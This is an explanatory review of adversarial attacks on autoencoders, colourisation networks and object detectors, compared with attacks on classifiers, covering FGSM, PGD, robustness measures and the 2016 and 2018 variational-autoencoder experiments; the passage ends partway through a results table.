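# Adversarial attacks on autoencoders, image colourisation networks and object detectors, compared with attacks on classifiers

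## What an attack means when the output is a label, an image or a set of boxes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to a model's input to cause a wrong output. The input is most often an image, and the change is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered this way. They studied classifiers, which are networks that pick one label from a fixed list. For every network they studied, they could change a correctly labelled image very slightly and get a wrong label. With AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, the typical change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

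Research since then has mostly stayed with classifiers. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) describes existing attacks as predominantly attacks on image classification, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) says the same of those in Torchattacks and Foolbox, two software packages for running attacks. Many networks, though, perform regression, which means that they output continuous numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a restored photograph or the coordinates of the corners of a box around a pedestrian. An attacker can use nearly the same tools on a regression network, but "success" no longer has an obvious meaning, so it is hard to say whether one kind of network is easier to attack than another.

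### What the networks take in and put out

A classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one score per class. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, takes in 784 values and outputs ten scores. The label is the class with the highest score, so it leaves out all other information about the scores.

An autoencoder takes in an image, outputs an image of the same size, and is trained to make the output match the input. One network, the encoder, turns the image into a latent code, which is a short list of numbers, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) writes this as Z = H(X) and X̂ = G(Z), with Z usually much smaller than the input X. To compress 784 pixels into a code of 30 numbers, the network has to keep what recurs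 across the training images and drop the rest.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds randomness to this. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling described it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, typically as a mean and a variance for each entry of the code. The decoder then receives one code drawn at random from that distribution, so two passes over the same image can give slightly different reconstructions. A second term in the training loss keeps the distributions close to a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard bell curve.

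A colourisation network takes in a grey image, with one brightness value per pixel, and predicts the missing colour, commonly as two more values per pixel that combine with the brightness to make a colour image. Several colourings may be plausible, since a grey photograph of a car does not show whether the car was red or blue. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) point out in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that an attacker knows the correct output of an autoencoder, because it is the input itself, but generally does not know the true colours behind a grey image.

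An object detector takes a photograph and outputs a list of variable length. Each entry contains a rectangle (four numbers), a class label and a confidence score, so a detector does both classification and regression. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give an object the wrong label or put its box in the wrong place. The usual accuracy score combines these errors, using a rule for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one.

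### The budget, and what the attacker knows

The attacker must keep the perturbation within a budget, written ε, which caps its size as measured by some norm. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because anyone can change a network's output by swapping the image for a different one. Most of the literature uses the L∞ or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

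The L∞ and L2 norms permit different changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both. Of these two changes, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows only the first, and an L2 budget of 1 allows only the second. Neither norm models human vision well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the L∞ budget as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and call for richer notions of similarity.

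Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker does not know the model's parameters, though some authors allow partial knowledge of the architecture or the training procedure. White-box attacks are the natural choice for measuring robustness, since a black-box attack may fail only because the attacker lacks information.

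Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack on a classifier is meant to produce any wrong label, and a targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen label. Szegedy and colleagues ran a targeted attack when they altered varied photographs so that AlexNet labelled all of them as ostriches.

### One gradient step, then many

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It reuses the machinery of training. During training, software computes a loss L, a number that is large when the output is bad, and finds how L changes with each weight. The attacker leaves the weights alone and finds how L changes with each input pixel. If raising a pixel would raise the loss, the attacker raises it by ε, and otherwise lowers it by ε:

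x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the clean image, f the network and y the correct output. The attacker then clips pixel values to the valid range. With ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, this single step raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier of MNIST digits to 99.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average magnitude 0.1, then moving every pixel by 0.1 (a tenth of its range) in the direction that raises the score will raise it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. With more pixels, the effect on the score grows while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

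A single large step relies on the gradient at the clean image still being roughly right at the far end of the step. Projected gradient descent, PGD, drops that assumption by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

1. Start from the clean image plus a random perturbation that lies within the budget.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
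4. Project back into the budget. For L∞, reset any pixel that has moved more than ε from its clean value to the limit. For L2, shrink the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
5. Clip all pixels to the valid range, and return to step 2.

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired output and takes steps that lower the loss. The same loop works for an image output, with the loss summed over all output pixels. However, Agnihotri and colleagues found that this sum can keep growing because some pixels go from wrong to very wrong while others stay correct. When they used plain PGD for a targeted attack on a network that estimates motion between video frames, it reached the target in some parts of the picture and left others nearly intact.

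In colourisation, the random start in step 1 can decide whether the attack works at all. Since the true colours are unknown, Balda and colleagues use the network's output on the clean image as the reference. At the clean image, the squared error against that reference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives no direction to move in. A small random displacement moves the attack to a point where the gradient is no longer zero. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, left out the random start because it made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

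Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they granted that isolated perturbations with a higher loss could exist. Their networks were classifiers, so the experiment doesn't guarantee the same behaviour for an autoencoder. For any network, the failure of one attack doesn't rule out the success of another.

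### Counting failures and measuring errors

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label. Balda and colleagues express this as a margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes, which turns negative when the label changes. If a network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30, an attack that moves the scores to 0.46 and 0.44 cuts the margin from 0.30 to 0.02 but still counts as a complete failure, because the label is still "cat". A slightly larger change, to 0.44 and 0.46, makes the label "dog" and counts as a complete success.

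An attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails on each image, so evaluators can count the successes. The fooling ratio, or attack success rate, is the share of correctly classified images whose label changes under attack. Definitions vary a little. *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares the attacked prediction with the true label, so its count also includes inputs the model already misclassified. Evaluators can also measure the perturbation budget needed to fool nearly every image. Balda and colleagues did this with DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for the smallest label-changing perturbation. To fool more than 99% of MNIST images, it needed an L∞ budget of 0.076 against a plain fully connected network and 0.164 against LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. By that measure LeNet-5 is about twice as robust, and evaluators can make the comparison without any further judgement about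 what counts as damage.

Regression offers no such point. "There is no natural margin in regression tasks", as Balda and colleagues put it. Their untargeted attacker simply makes the output error as large as the budget allows:

maximise ‖y − f(x + η)‖² subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

where η is the perturbation. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, covers both cases with one definition, the adversarial risk: the average, over the data, of the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Only the loss function differs. The loss that counts misclassifications stays at zero while the top class keeps its place and then jumps to one. Squared error rises continuously from the first tiny change, so almost any perturbation "succeeds" to some degree.

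The attacker also has more possible goals. Heinrich and colleagues note that an untargeted attack on a forecast may produce a value so implausible that an operator notices it. They add a semi-targeted attack, which does as much damage as possible while keeping the output within bounds the attacker sets. A targeted regression attack aims at a chosen value. The evaluator measures how close the output came, but how close is close enough depends on what the attacker wanted. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), an attack with a budget of 0.2 on a model of California house prices cut the typical distance between the prediction and the attacker's chosen value from 2.27 to 0.36.

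An evaluator can always set a threshold for the change in output and count the attacks that reach it. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) used this method on models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from brain signals. An attack succeeded if it raised the output by at least 0.2, and nearly all did. But that threshold was close to the models' ordinary error on clean data, which was about 0.13 to 0.24. With a threshold of 1.0, the success rate for the same models might have been very different.

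For images the usual yardstick is the mean squared error (MSE): take the difference at each pixel, square it, and average over the image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If every pixel moves by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30.1 dB. If every pixel moves by 16, the MSE is 256 and the PSNR falls to about 24.0 dB. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer, so an attacker wants the output's PSNR to be low.

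Changes that look very different can have the same MSE. In a 256-by-256 image, shifting every pixel by 8 levels gives an MSE of 64, and so does shifting a single 16-by-16 patch by 128 levels. The PSNR is 30.1 dB in both cases, but a viewer would hardly notice the uniform shift and would easily see the altered patch. The measured distance also depends on the reference image. An autoencoder blurs even clean inputs, so comparing its attacked output with the original image measures the blur and the attack together, whereas comparing it with the clean reconstruction isolates the attack.

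### Random noise of the same size

A network whose output gets worse under attack might do as badly under any disturbance of the same size. To test whether the attacker's choice of perturbation mattered, researchers can add random noise with the same norm and compare the results. For an L∞ budget, Balda and colleagues move each pixel up or down by ε with equal probability, and for an L2 budget they draw Gaussian noise and rescale it to length ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, includes a noise test of this kind in its checklist for common evaluation flaws. Some researchers still skip the test. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists its absence among the faults in the evaluation of a defence named Sabre.

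Classifiers are far more vulnerable to adversarial distortions than to random noise of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues reduced two small MNIST networks to 0% accuracy with distortions of about 0.06 per pixel. Larger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors. At a standard deviation of 1, where the digits are hardly readable, the networks still labelled about half the images correctly. The regression models of Meng and colleagues behaved the same way. Noise about as large as the largest perturbations from their attacks had a success rate of 0.00%.

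The weighted sum described earlier explains this. If all the weights have magnitude 0.1 and each of the 784 pixels moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.28. The attack shifted it by 7.84, which is larger by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved more generally that random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that changes the label, where d is the number of input values, to change it too. The result holds for linear classifiers, and for others if the boundary between classes is not too curved. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is close to 390.

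That factor describes a change in one score, but an image output has thousands of values that can all change. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would pass every perturbation through unchanged. If each input pixel moved up or down by 8 levels, the output would have a PSNR of 30.1 dB against the clean image, whether the attacker chose the signs carefully or at random. The drop in PSNR would reflect faithful copying, and the gap between attack and noise would be zero. Other autoencoders can amplify some patterns and suppress others. How strongly they do so depends on how each output value responds to each input value, which an analysis of the Jacobian measures.

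## The 2016 experiment that found autoencoders harder to attack than classifiers

Researchers working on adversarial images first tried autoencoders as a defence. They passed an image through an autoencoder before classifying it, hoping that the compression would remove the perturbation, but this only partly worked. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) attacked the autoencoder itself, which as far as they knew nobody had tried before. They found it much more robust than a classifier, and attributed part of the difference to how a classifier turns its scores into probabilities.

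### Giving one image the code of another

The attacker starts with two images, for example a 7 and a 3, and tries to alter the 7 slightly so that the autoencoder outputs the 3. Tabacof and colleagues wanted the network to produce a valid image of their choosing, a more ambitious goal than ruining the reconstruction of the 7.

The researchers tried the obvious method, minimising the distance between the output and the target image, but it only blurred the reconstruction. They don't say why, but a likely reason is that squared distance favours intermediate values. If a pixel is white in the original and black in the target, turning it mid-grey removes three quarters of the squared error at that pixel, so a blurred mix of the two digits already has a much lower error than the original digit.

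They attacked the latent code instead. The decoder receives nothing but the code, so if the altered 7 has the same code as the 3, the decoder will draw the 3. The attacker solves this problem:

minimise Δ(z_a, z_t) + C · ‖d‖ subject to L ≤ x + d ≤ U

Here x is the original image, d the distortion, z_a the code of the distorted image x + d, and z_t the code of the target. Δ measures how far apart the two codes are. L and U are the lowest and highest valid pixel values. Tabacof (2017) retells the experiment in a master's dissertation, *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, and gives the size term as the squared L2 norm. L-BFGS-B, an off-the-shelf optimiser that can keep every pixel within its bounds, searches for the best d.

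The constant C controls the amount of distortion, as the budget ε does in PGD. A very large C penalises distortion so heavily that the attacker leaves the image almost unchanged, while a C near zero lets the attacker match the code regardless of distortion. Tabacof and colleagues also considered a fixed L∞ limit small enough to keep the change imperceptible, but found it too restrictive because the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the targets. For a classifier, an attacker can search for the C that gives the smallest label-changing distortion. An autoencoder has no such point, so they ran the attack over a wide range of C and looked at the whole curve.

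For an ordinary autoencoder, Δ was the L2 distance between the two codes. For a VAE, the attacker has to compare two distributions, each with a mean μ and a variance σ² for every entry of the code. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For the independent normal distributions that these encoders output, it has an exact formula:

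KL = ½ Σ [ (μ_t − μ_a)² / σ_a² + σ_t² / σ_a² − 1 + ln(σ_a² / σ_t²) ]

where the sum runs over the entries of the code. If the variances already match, only the first term is left, and it measures the gap between the means relative to the spread. A gap of 0.5 contributes 12.5 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.125 when it is 1. That weighting makes sense for a VAE. The decoder receives a random draw, so a gap of 0.5 disappears in the noise of a wide distribution and stands out clearly in a narrow one. A plain L2 distance between the means would treat both gaps alike. The exact formula also means that the attacker needn't draw random codes during the search. Tabacof and colleagues report that KL worked better than L2 on VAEs and was easier to justify.

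### Twenty-five pairs and a hundred settings

Tabacof and colleagues attacked a VAE and an ordinary deterministic autoencoder on each of two datasets of small images. The first was MNIST, with every pixel set to pure black or white, and the second was SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which consists of 32-by-32 colour crops of house numbers. The MNIST autoencoders were fully connected networks with 20 latent variables, and the SVHN autoencoders were convolutional networks with 100.

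For each dataset, the researchers picked 25 pairs of original and target images at random. They attacked each pair with 100 values of C, spaced logarithmically from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰, for a total of 2,500 attacks per autoencoder. For the VAEs, they decoded each attacked image 100 times to average out the randomness.

Each attack gave one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the L2 size of the distortion, scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means the full distance between the original and the target. At 1, the attacker could have just replaced one image with the other. The vertical axis shows the distance from the output to the target image, scaled between the worst and best results an attacker could expect. The worst is the network's reconstruction of the untouched original, and the best is its reconstruction of the target, since even a perfect attack can't make the network reconstruct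 the target better than it normally does.

For example, suppose the original and target images are 10 units apart, the network's reconstruction of the target is 3 units from the target, and its reconstruction of the original is 11 units from the target. An attack with a distortion of 4 that leaves the output 7 units from the target would appear at 4 / 10 = 0.4 on the horizontal axis and (7 − 3) / (11 − 3) = 0.5 on the vertical axis.

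They then attacked classifiers for the same two datasets using nearly the same protocol, with a chosen wrong class in place of the target image and C ranging from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2²⁰. For each attack they recorded the distortion and the probabilities of the original and chosen classes. They shifted each curve so that zero marked the distortion at which the two classes were equally probable, rather than scaling the graphs by the distance between two images, since there was no second image.

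### Each gain cost a proportional amount of distortion

Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. The attacker had to distort the input heavily to get an output very close to the target. By tuning C by hand, Tabacof and colleagues could find intermediate cases where the input still resembled the original and the output had begun to resemble the target.

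The curves were close to straight lines, so each step towards the target required a proportional increase in distortion. The researchers had hoped for a sudden drop at some level of distortion, where the reconstruction would switch from one digit to the other. The line ended at a "hinge", where the distorted image's code was essentially the same as the target's and more distortion gained nothing. A hinge further to the right meant that the network was more resistant.

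A straight line by itself is a poor measure of robustness, and the position of the hinge matters more. An autoencoder that copies every input perfectly is as robust as an autoencoder can reasonably be, because its output shows just what went in. The attacker's best move against it is to fade the target into the original, and a fade of 30% brings the output 30% of the way to the target. On the scaled graph this gives a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right, with the hinge at 1. In every series the hinge came well before 1, which means the attacker could make the autoencoder output the whole target with less distortion than it would take to paste the target into the input. The real autoencoders were therefore more vulnerable than a perfect copier.

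Even an early hinge could partly be explained by something other than the attack. A network trained only on digits tends to output something digit-like, so it might turn a plain 60% blend of a 3 over a 7 into a clean 3. Tabacof and colleagues report no tests with blended images or with random noise of the same size, so their graphs can't separate the effect of a carefully chosen distortion from this tendency.

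VAEs seemed slightly more resistant than deterministic autoencoders, but the evidence is thin. The authors read the difference off graphs of 25 curves each, without a statistical test. The attacks also differed, using KL divergence on the VAEs and L2 distance on the deterministic autoencoders.

The difference between datasets was larger, with MNIST much more resistant than SVHN. The researchers weren't surprised, since large, complex models generally seem more susceptible to attack. But the two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which differences mattered. An SVHN image has 3,072 input values against 784 for MNIST, and the SVHN autoencoder was convolutional, with a code five times as long. Forcing MNIST to black and white probably also made it more resistant, because every pixel then starts at one end of its valid range and the attacker can move it in only one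 direction.

The paper shows the hinges only as graphs, but others can measure them using the code, trained networks and result files that Tabacof and colleagues put online. The same laboratory later reduced the graphs to a single score, the area under the curve.

### Why a label appears to flip suddenly

When they plotted the classifiers' probabilities against distortion, they saw the sudden change they had expected from the autoencoders. The probability of the chosen wrong class stayed near zero, then rose sharply.

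They suspected that the probability scale might be producing the jump. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, the probability of the original class depends only on the gap g between its score and the other one:

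p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Suppose the gap g is 4 on the clean image and falls by 2 for each unit of distortion d, so g = 4 − 2d.

| Distortion d | Logit gap 4 − 2d | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 |

The gap falls by the same amount at every step, but the probability falls by 0.10 in the first step, 0.38 in each of the next two, and 0.10 in the last. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think that the attack had little effect at first and then suddenly a large one.

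Tabacof and colleagues undid this step by converting each probability back with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)), which returns the gap in the two-class case. The curves became nearly straight. They concluded that a classifier has the same internal trade-off as an autoencoder, but the final normalisation hides it. They saw this as support for Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly.

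Goodfellow and colleagues had already published a similar graph. They moved one MNIST image of a 4 progressively further in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotted all ten logits, each of which was piecewise linear. They kept the direction fixed, whereas the 2016 attack searched for a new distortion at every value of C. The 2016 result is therefore more general, but it is weaker evidence about the shape of the network's function, because a linear trade-off can arise even when each point comes from a different distortion.

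*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) provides some direct evidence that near-linearity doesn't explain attacks on internal codes. Its attack matched one image's internal values to another's before Tabacof and colleagues did, but in classifiers of photographs. To test the linear account, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the original image and optimised the perturbation against that. This moved the image's internal values at most about 20% of the way to the other image's, whereas the attack on the real network moved them at least halfway in all but the earliest layers.

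The logit view has held up better as an account of how labels change. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) applies it to whole test sets, linking the share of images fooled at a small budget to the distribution of gaps between the top two logits, since a weak attack can flip only the images whose gap was small to begin with. That distribution is roughly flat near zero in all the datasets and models the paper covers, so doubling a small budget fools about twice as many images. The share of fooled images rises smoothly with the budget, even though each image flips at a single point.

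Probabilities can also make a strong attack look weak. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks that raise the scores of several classes at once. ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier, gave these images higher scores but lower confidence, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

Tabacof and colleagues also argued that the softmax normalisation helps the attacker, because a proportional change in the logits becomes a much larger change in probability. The probability does change that way, but the label is no easier to change, because the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability. In the table, the label changes just past d = 2 whichever column the evaluator reads, and it would change there even without softmax. The attacker's advantage comes from the rule that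 counts any change of label as a complete success. In the dissertation, Tabacof comes closer to this view and attributes the extra difficulty of attacking autoencoders to the lack of a binary decision on whether one was fooled.

### Drawing a chosen image is a harder goal than changing a label

The success rule alone could produce a gap between two equally sensitive networks. Suppose an autoencoder, like the classifier in the table, responds in strict proportion to distortion, and its output moves a quarter of the way to the target with each unit. The classifier's label changes just past d = 2, so its attacker can stop there. At that distortion the autoencoder's output is only halfway to the target, and its attacker has to continue to d = 4 to get a clean copy. The autoencoder appears twice as robust only because its attacker has to go further to succeed.

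Both attacks were targeted, but the autoencoder attack also had a narrower goal. The classifier attack needed only an image that the network would label "3", while the autoencoder attack aimed for one particular 3, with its own slant and thickness. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* that an attack on a classifier often concentrates on one or two output values, while an attack on an autoencoder has to deal with a very high-dimensional output.

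In a simple model, the distortion an attack needs grows with the square root of the number of latent entries it must move. Suppose each entry of the latent code responds to its own pattern of pixels, the patterns are at right angles to one another, and moving any one entry as far as required takes an L2 distortion of 1. Moving 20 entries then takes a distortion of √20, or about 4.5, and moving 100 takes 10. Real codes are less regular, and the number of entries can't be the only factor, because SVHN, with 100 entries, was easier to attack than MNIST, with 20.

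Sabour and colleagues showed that a small change to an image can bring thousands of a network's internal values close to those of another image. They attacked Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet that takes in 154,587 values, and tried to match the other image's 4,096 values in a late layer. When no pixel value could move by more than 10 levels out of 255, which is barely perceptible, they reduced the distance between the two sets of values to an average of 12% of the original. In a run of 100 pairs, Caffenet gave 95% of the altered images the other image's label. Raising the limit helped less at higher levels. A limit of 5 levels removed 68% of the distance, the next 5 levels removed another 20%, and the 15 after that removed only 7%.

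The same method often worked poorly on small images. With LeNet, a small classifier, it worked for some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to loosen the limit until traces of the second image showed. Tabacof and colleagues had much the same difficulty with autoencoders. This shared difficulty suggests that a good part of the 2016 gap came from requiring a full match on small images and had little to do with whether the network outputs a label or a picture.

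Small images alone can't explain why the autoencoders were harder to attack than the classifiers, because Tabacof and colleagues trained both on the same two datasets and the classifiers were still easy to fool. Small images can explain why the distortions needed for a full match were so visible, since an attacker with 784 pixels has less room to spread out the changes than one with 150,000. However, image size doesn't reliably predict how hard an autoencoder is to attack. The face dataset that Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues added had the largest images in their test and was the hardest to attack.

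There may also be a real difference between the networks. A classifier's late layers can give nearly the same values to very different pictures without making it less accurate. An autoencoder has to give different images different codes, or its decoder couldn't reconstruct them. Training therefore makes it less likely, at least near the training images, that very different images will have nearly the same code, which is what the code attack needs. The 2016 experiment doesn't isolate this effect, but the objections don't rule it out.

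The size of the gap is even harder to determine, because the experiment had no common unit of success. The autoencoder graphs measured distortion as a fraction of the distance between two images, and the classifier graphs measured it from the point where the label changed. Tabacof and colleagues judged by eye that autoencoders were "much harder" to attack, without plotting both on one scale or giving a figure for how much more distortion an autoencoder needed.

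The observation that small distortions left reconstructions "essentially untouched" is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on how close the output came to the target. But those distortions were still designed to make the autoencoder produce a different image. An attacker who only wanted to do damage would have chosen different distortions of the same size. In later work, such as *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025), the goal is usually to damage either the output or the code. The output attack failed in 2016, but the same laboratory had made it work by 2018.

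Attacks on autoencoders and classifiers can be measured in the same unit by using a classifier to evaluate the autoencoder. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues describe a method by Kos, Fischer and Song, who trained a separate classifier on the latent codes and counted how often an attack misled it. An attack on an autoencoder then succeeds or fails on each image, as it does on a classifier. The method needs labelled data. It also counts any 3 as a success, whereas the 2016 attack aimed for a particular 3, so it removes much of the difference in difficulty between the two goals.

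## The 2018 test of four variational autoencoders: attacking the code or the output

The practice of using a classifier to judge attacks on autoencoders dates from about the same time as the 2016 experiment. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) imagined two people who save bandwidth by sharing an autoencoder. The sender transmits only the latent code of each picture, and the receiver decodes it. An attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, the sender passes it on, and the receiver sees a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

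An attacker can target an autoencoder's latent code or its decoded image. Kos and colleagues tried both and found that the better choice depended on the dataset. Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle then compared the two attacks on more architectures in 2018. One of their networks appeared nearly immune to attacks on the code but only moderately resistant to attacks on the output.

### Three attacks on the same network

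Most of Kos and colleagues' results concern the VAE-GAN, a VAE trained alongside a second network that is trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. This makes the reconstructions sharper. Each attack used an optimiser to minimise the sum of a loss for missing the attack's goal and the size of the perturbation multiplied by a weight λ. Only the loss differed between attacks.

The classifier attack used a classifier trained to predict the digit from the latent code, and altered the image until the classifier predicted the target digit. The output attack ran the altered image through the encoder and decoder and used the VAE's own training loss to compare the result with the network's reconstruction of the target. The latent attack minimised the L2 distance between the altered image's code and the target's code, much like Tabacof and colleagues' attack.

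To score an attack, the researchers reconstructed the altered image, encoded the reconstruction, and had the classifier label this second code. The first code would have been unreliable because the attacker had already manipulated it. An attack succeeded if the label was the digit the attacker had chosen.

The classifier attack shows why the extra pass matters. On MNIST, it cut the classifier's accuracy on the first code to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other, but it changed the reconstructions much less reliably. When the target was 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. The classifier was easier to fool than the decoder, though both received the same code. This agrees with the 2016 finding, but the comparison isn't fair because the attack was designed to fool the classifier.

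The latent and output attacks did about equally well on MNIST. The tables for the two attacks agree to two decimal places for all 90 pairs of starting and target digits. Kos and colleagues say identical results are expected because both attacks aimed at the same images. But two separate searches are unlikely to match this closely, so one table may be a copy of the other.

On SVHN, the latent attack produced the chosen digit 51% of the time, averaged over the 90 pairs, and the output attack only 3%. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, the researchers judged the results by eye because faces have no natural classes, and they preferred those of the output attack. Its perturbations were also slightly smaller, with an L2 size of 8.98 against 9.78 for the latent attack.

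Kos and colleagues also tested random noise on MNIST. Noise as large as the perturbations from a one-step version of the classifier attack did not significantly change the reconstructions.

The choice of λ may explain part of the gap on SVHN. Both attacks used λ = 10 there, but distances between codes and distances between pictures are on different scales, so the same λ can restrain one attack much more than the other. A fairer comparison would use many values of λ.

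### Turning the curve into a single number

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did this with 51 values of the weight, C, for each pair of images. They plotted the results on the same kind of graph as in the 2016 experiment, with the scaled distortion on the horizontal axis and the output's scaled distance from the target on the vertical. They then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which they named the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC) and reported multiplied by 100. A higher score means more resistance.

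If the curve falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a distortion of h, the area is h/2. A network that reproduces the whole target at half the full distance therefore scores 25. An autoencoder that copies its input perfectly scores 50, because its curve reaches zero only at 1. A score far above 50 needs explaining, since it means the attack did worse than simply fading the input into the target would do against a perfect copier.

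They also tried other measures, such as the slope of a line fitted to the points, but found that the area agreed better with their visual impression. The area has a drawback for anyone concerned with small perturbations, because it weights every level of distortion equally, up to complete replacement of the image. Suppose one network's output moves halfway to the target at a distortion of 0.05 and covers the rest evenly by a distortion of 1, while another's moves evenly all the way and arrives at 0.55. Both score 27.5, but at a distortion of 0.05 the second output has covered only 9% of the distance.

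### Six networks and 72 treatments

The first two networks were a fully connected VAE and a convolutional one. The other four were versions of DRAW, which Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2015) introduced in *DRAW*. DRAW is a variational autoencoder that builds its picture in steps on a "canvas", c. At each step t it does the following:

1. It subtracts the current picture from the input to find what is still missing: x̂ₜ = x − σ(cₜ₋₁), where σ squeezes canvas values into the range from 0 to 1.
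2. The encoder takes in the image, this error image and the decoder's previous state, and outputs a distribution over codes.
3. The decoder receives a random draw zₜ from that distribution and adds its contribution to the canvas: cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + write(hₜ), where hₜ is the decoder's new state.

With attention, DRAW reads and writes through a small window, and the decoder sets the window's position and zoom at each step. Without attention, it reads and writes the whole image at every step. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested DRAW with 1 step and with 16, each with and without attention.

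The 2018 test used six networks, each trained on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA with a small and a large code for each dataset. Attacking both the code and the output gave 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 treatments. All treatments on a dataset used the same 20 image pairs. Because the networks are random, every point on a curve was an average over 128 attacks. The code attack minimised KL divergence, and the output attack minimised the L2 distance to the target image.

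The scores below are averages over the two code sizes. The 95% confidence intervals are between ±1 and ±6 points.

| Layer attacked and dataset | VAE | Convolutional VAE | DRAW, 1 step, no attention | DRAW, 1 step, attention | DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | DRAW, 16 steps, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: MNIST | 27 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 71 | 91 |
| Code: SVHN | 19 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 74 | 96 |
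| Code: CelebA | 31 | 28 | 21 | 36 | 81 | 97 |
| **Code: average** | 25 | 27 | 19 | 33 | 75 | 95 |
| Output: MNIST | 35 | 56 | 38 | 48 | 29 | 69 |
| Output: SVHN | 19 | 19 | 13 | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| Output: CelebA | 27 | 24 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 40 |
| **Output: average** | 27 | 33 | 27 | 37 | 26 | 47 |

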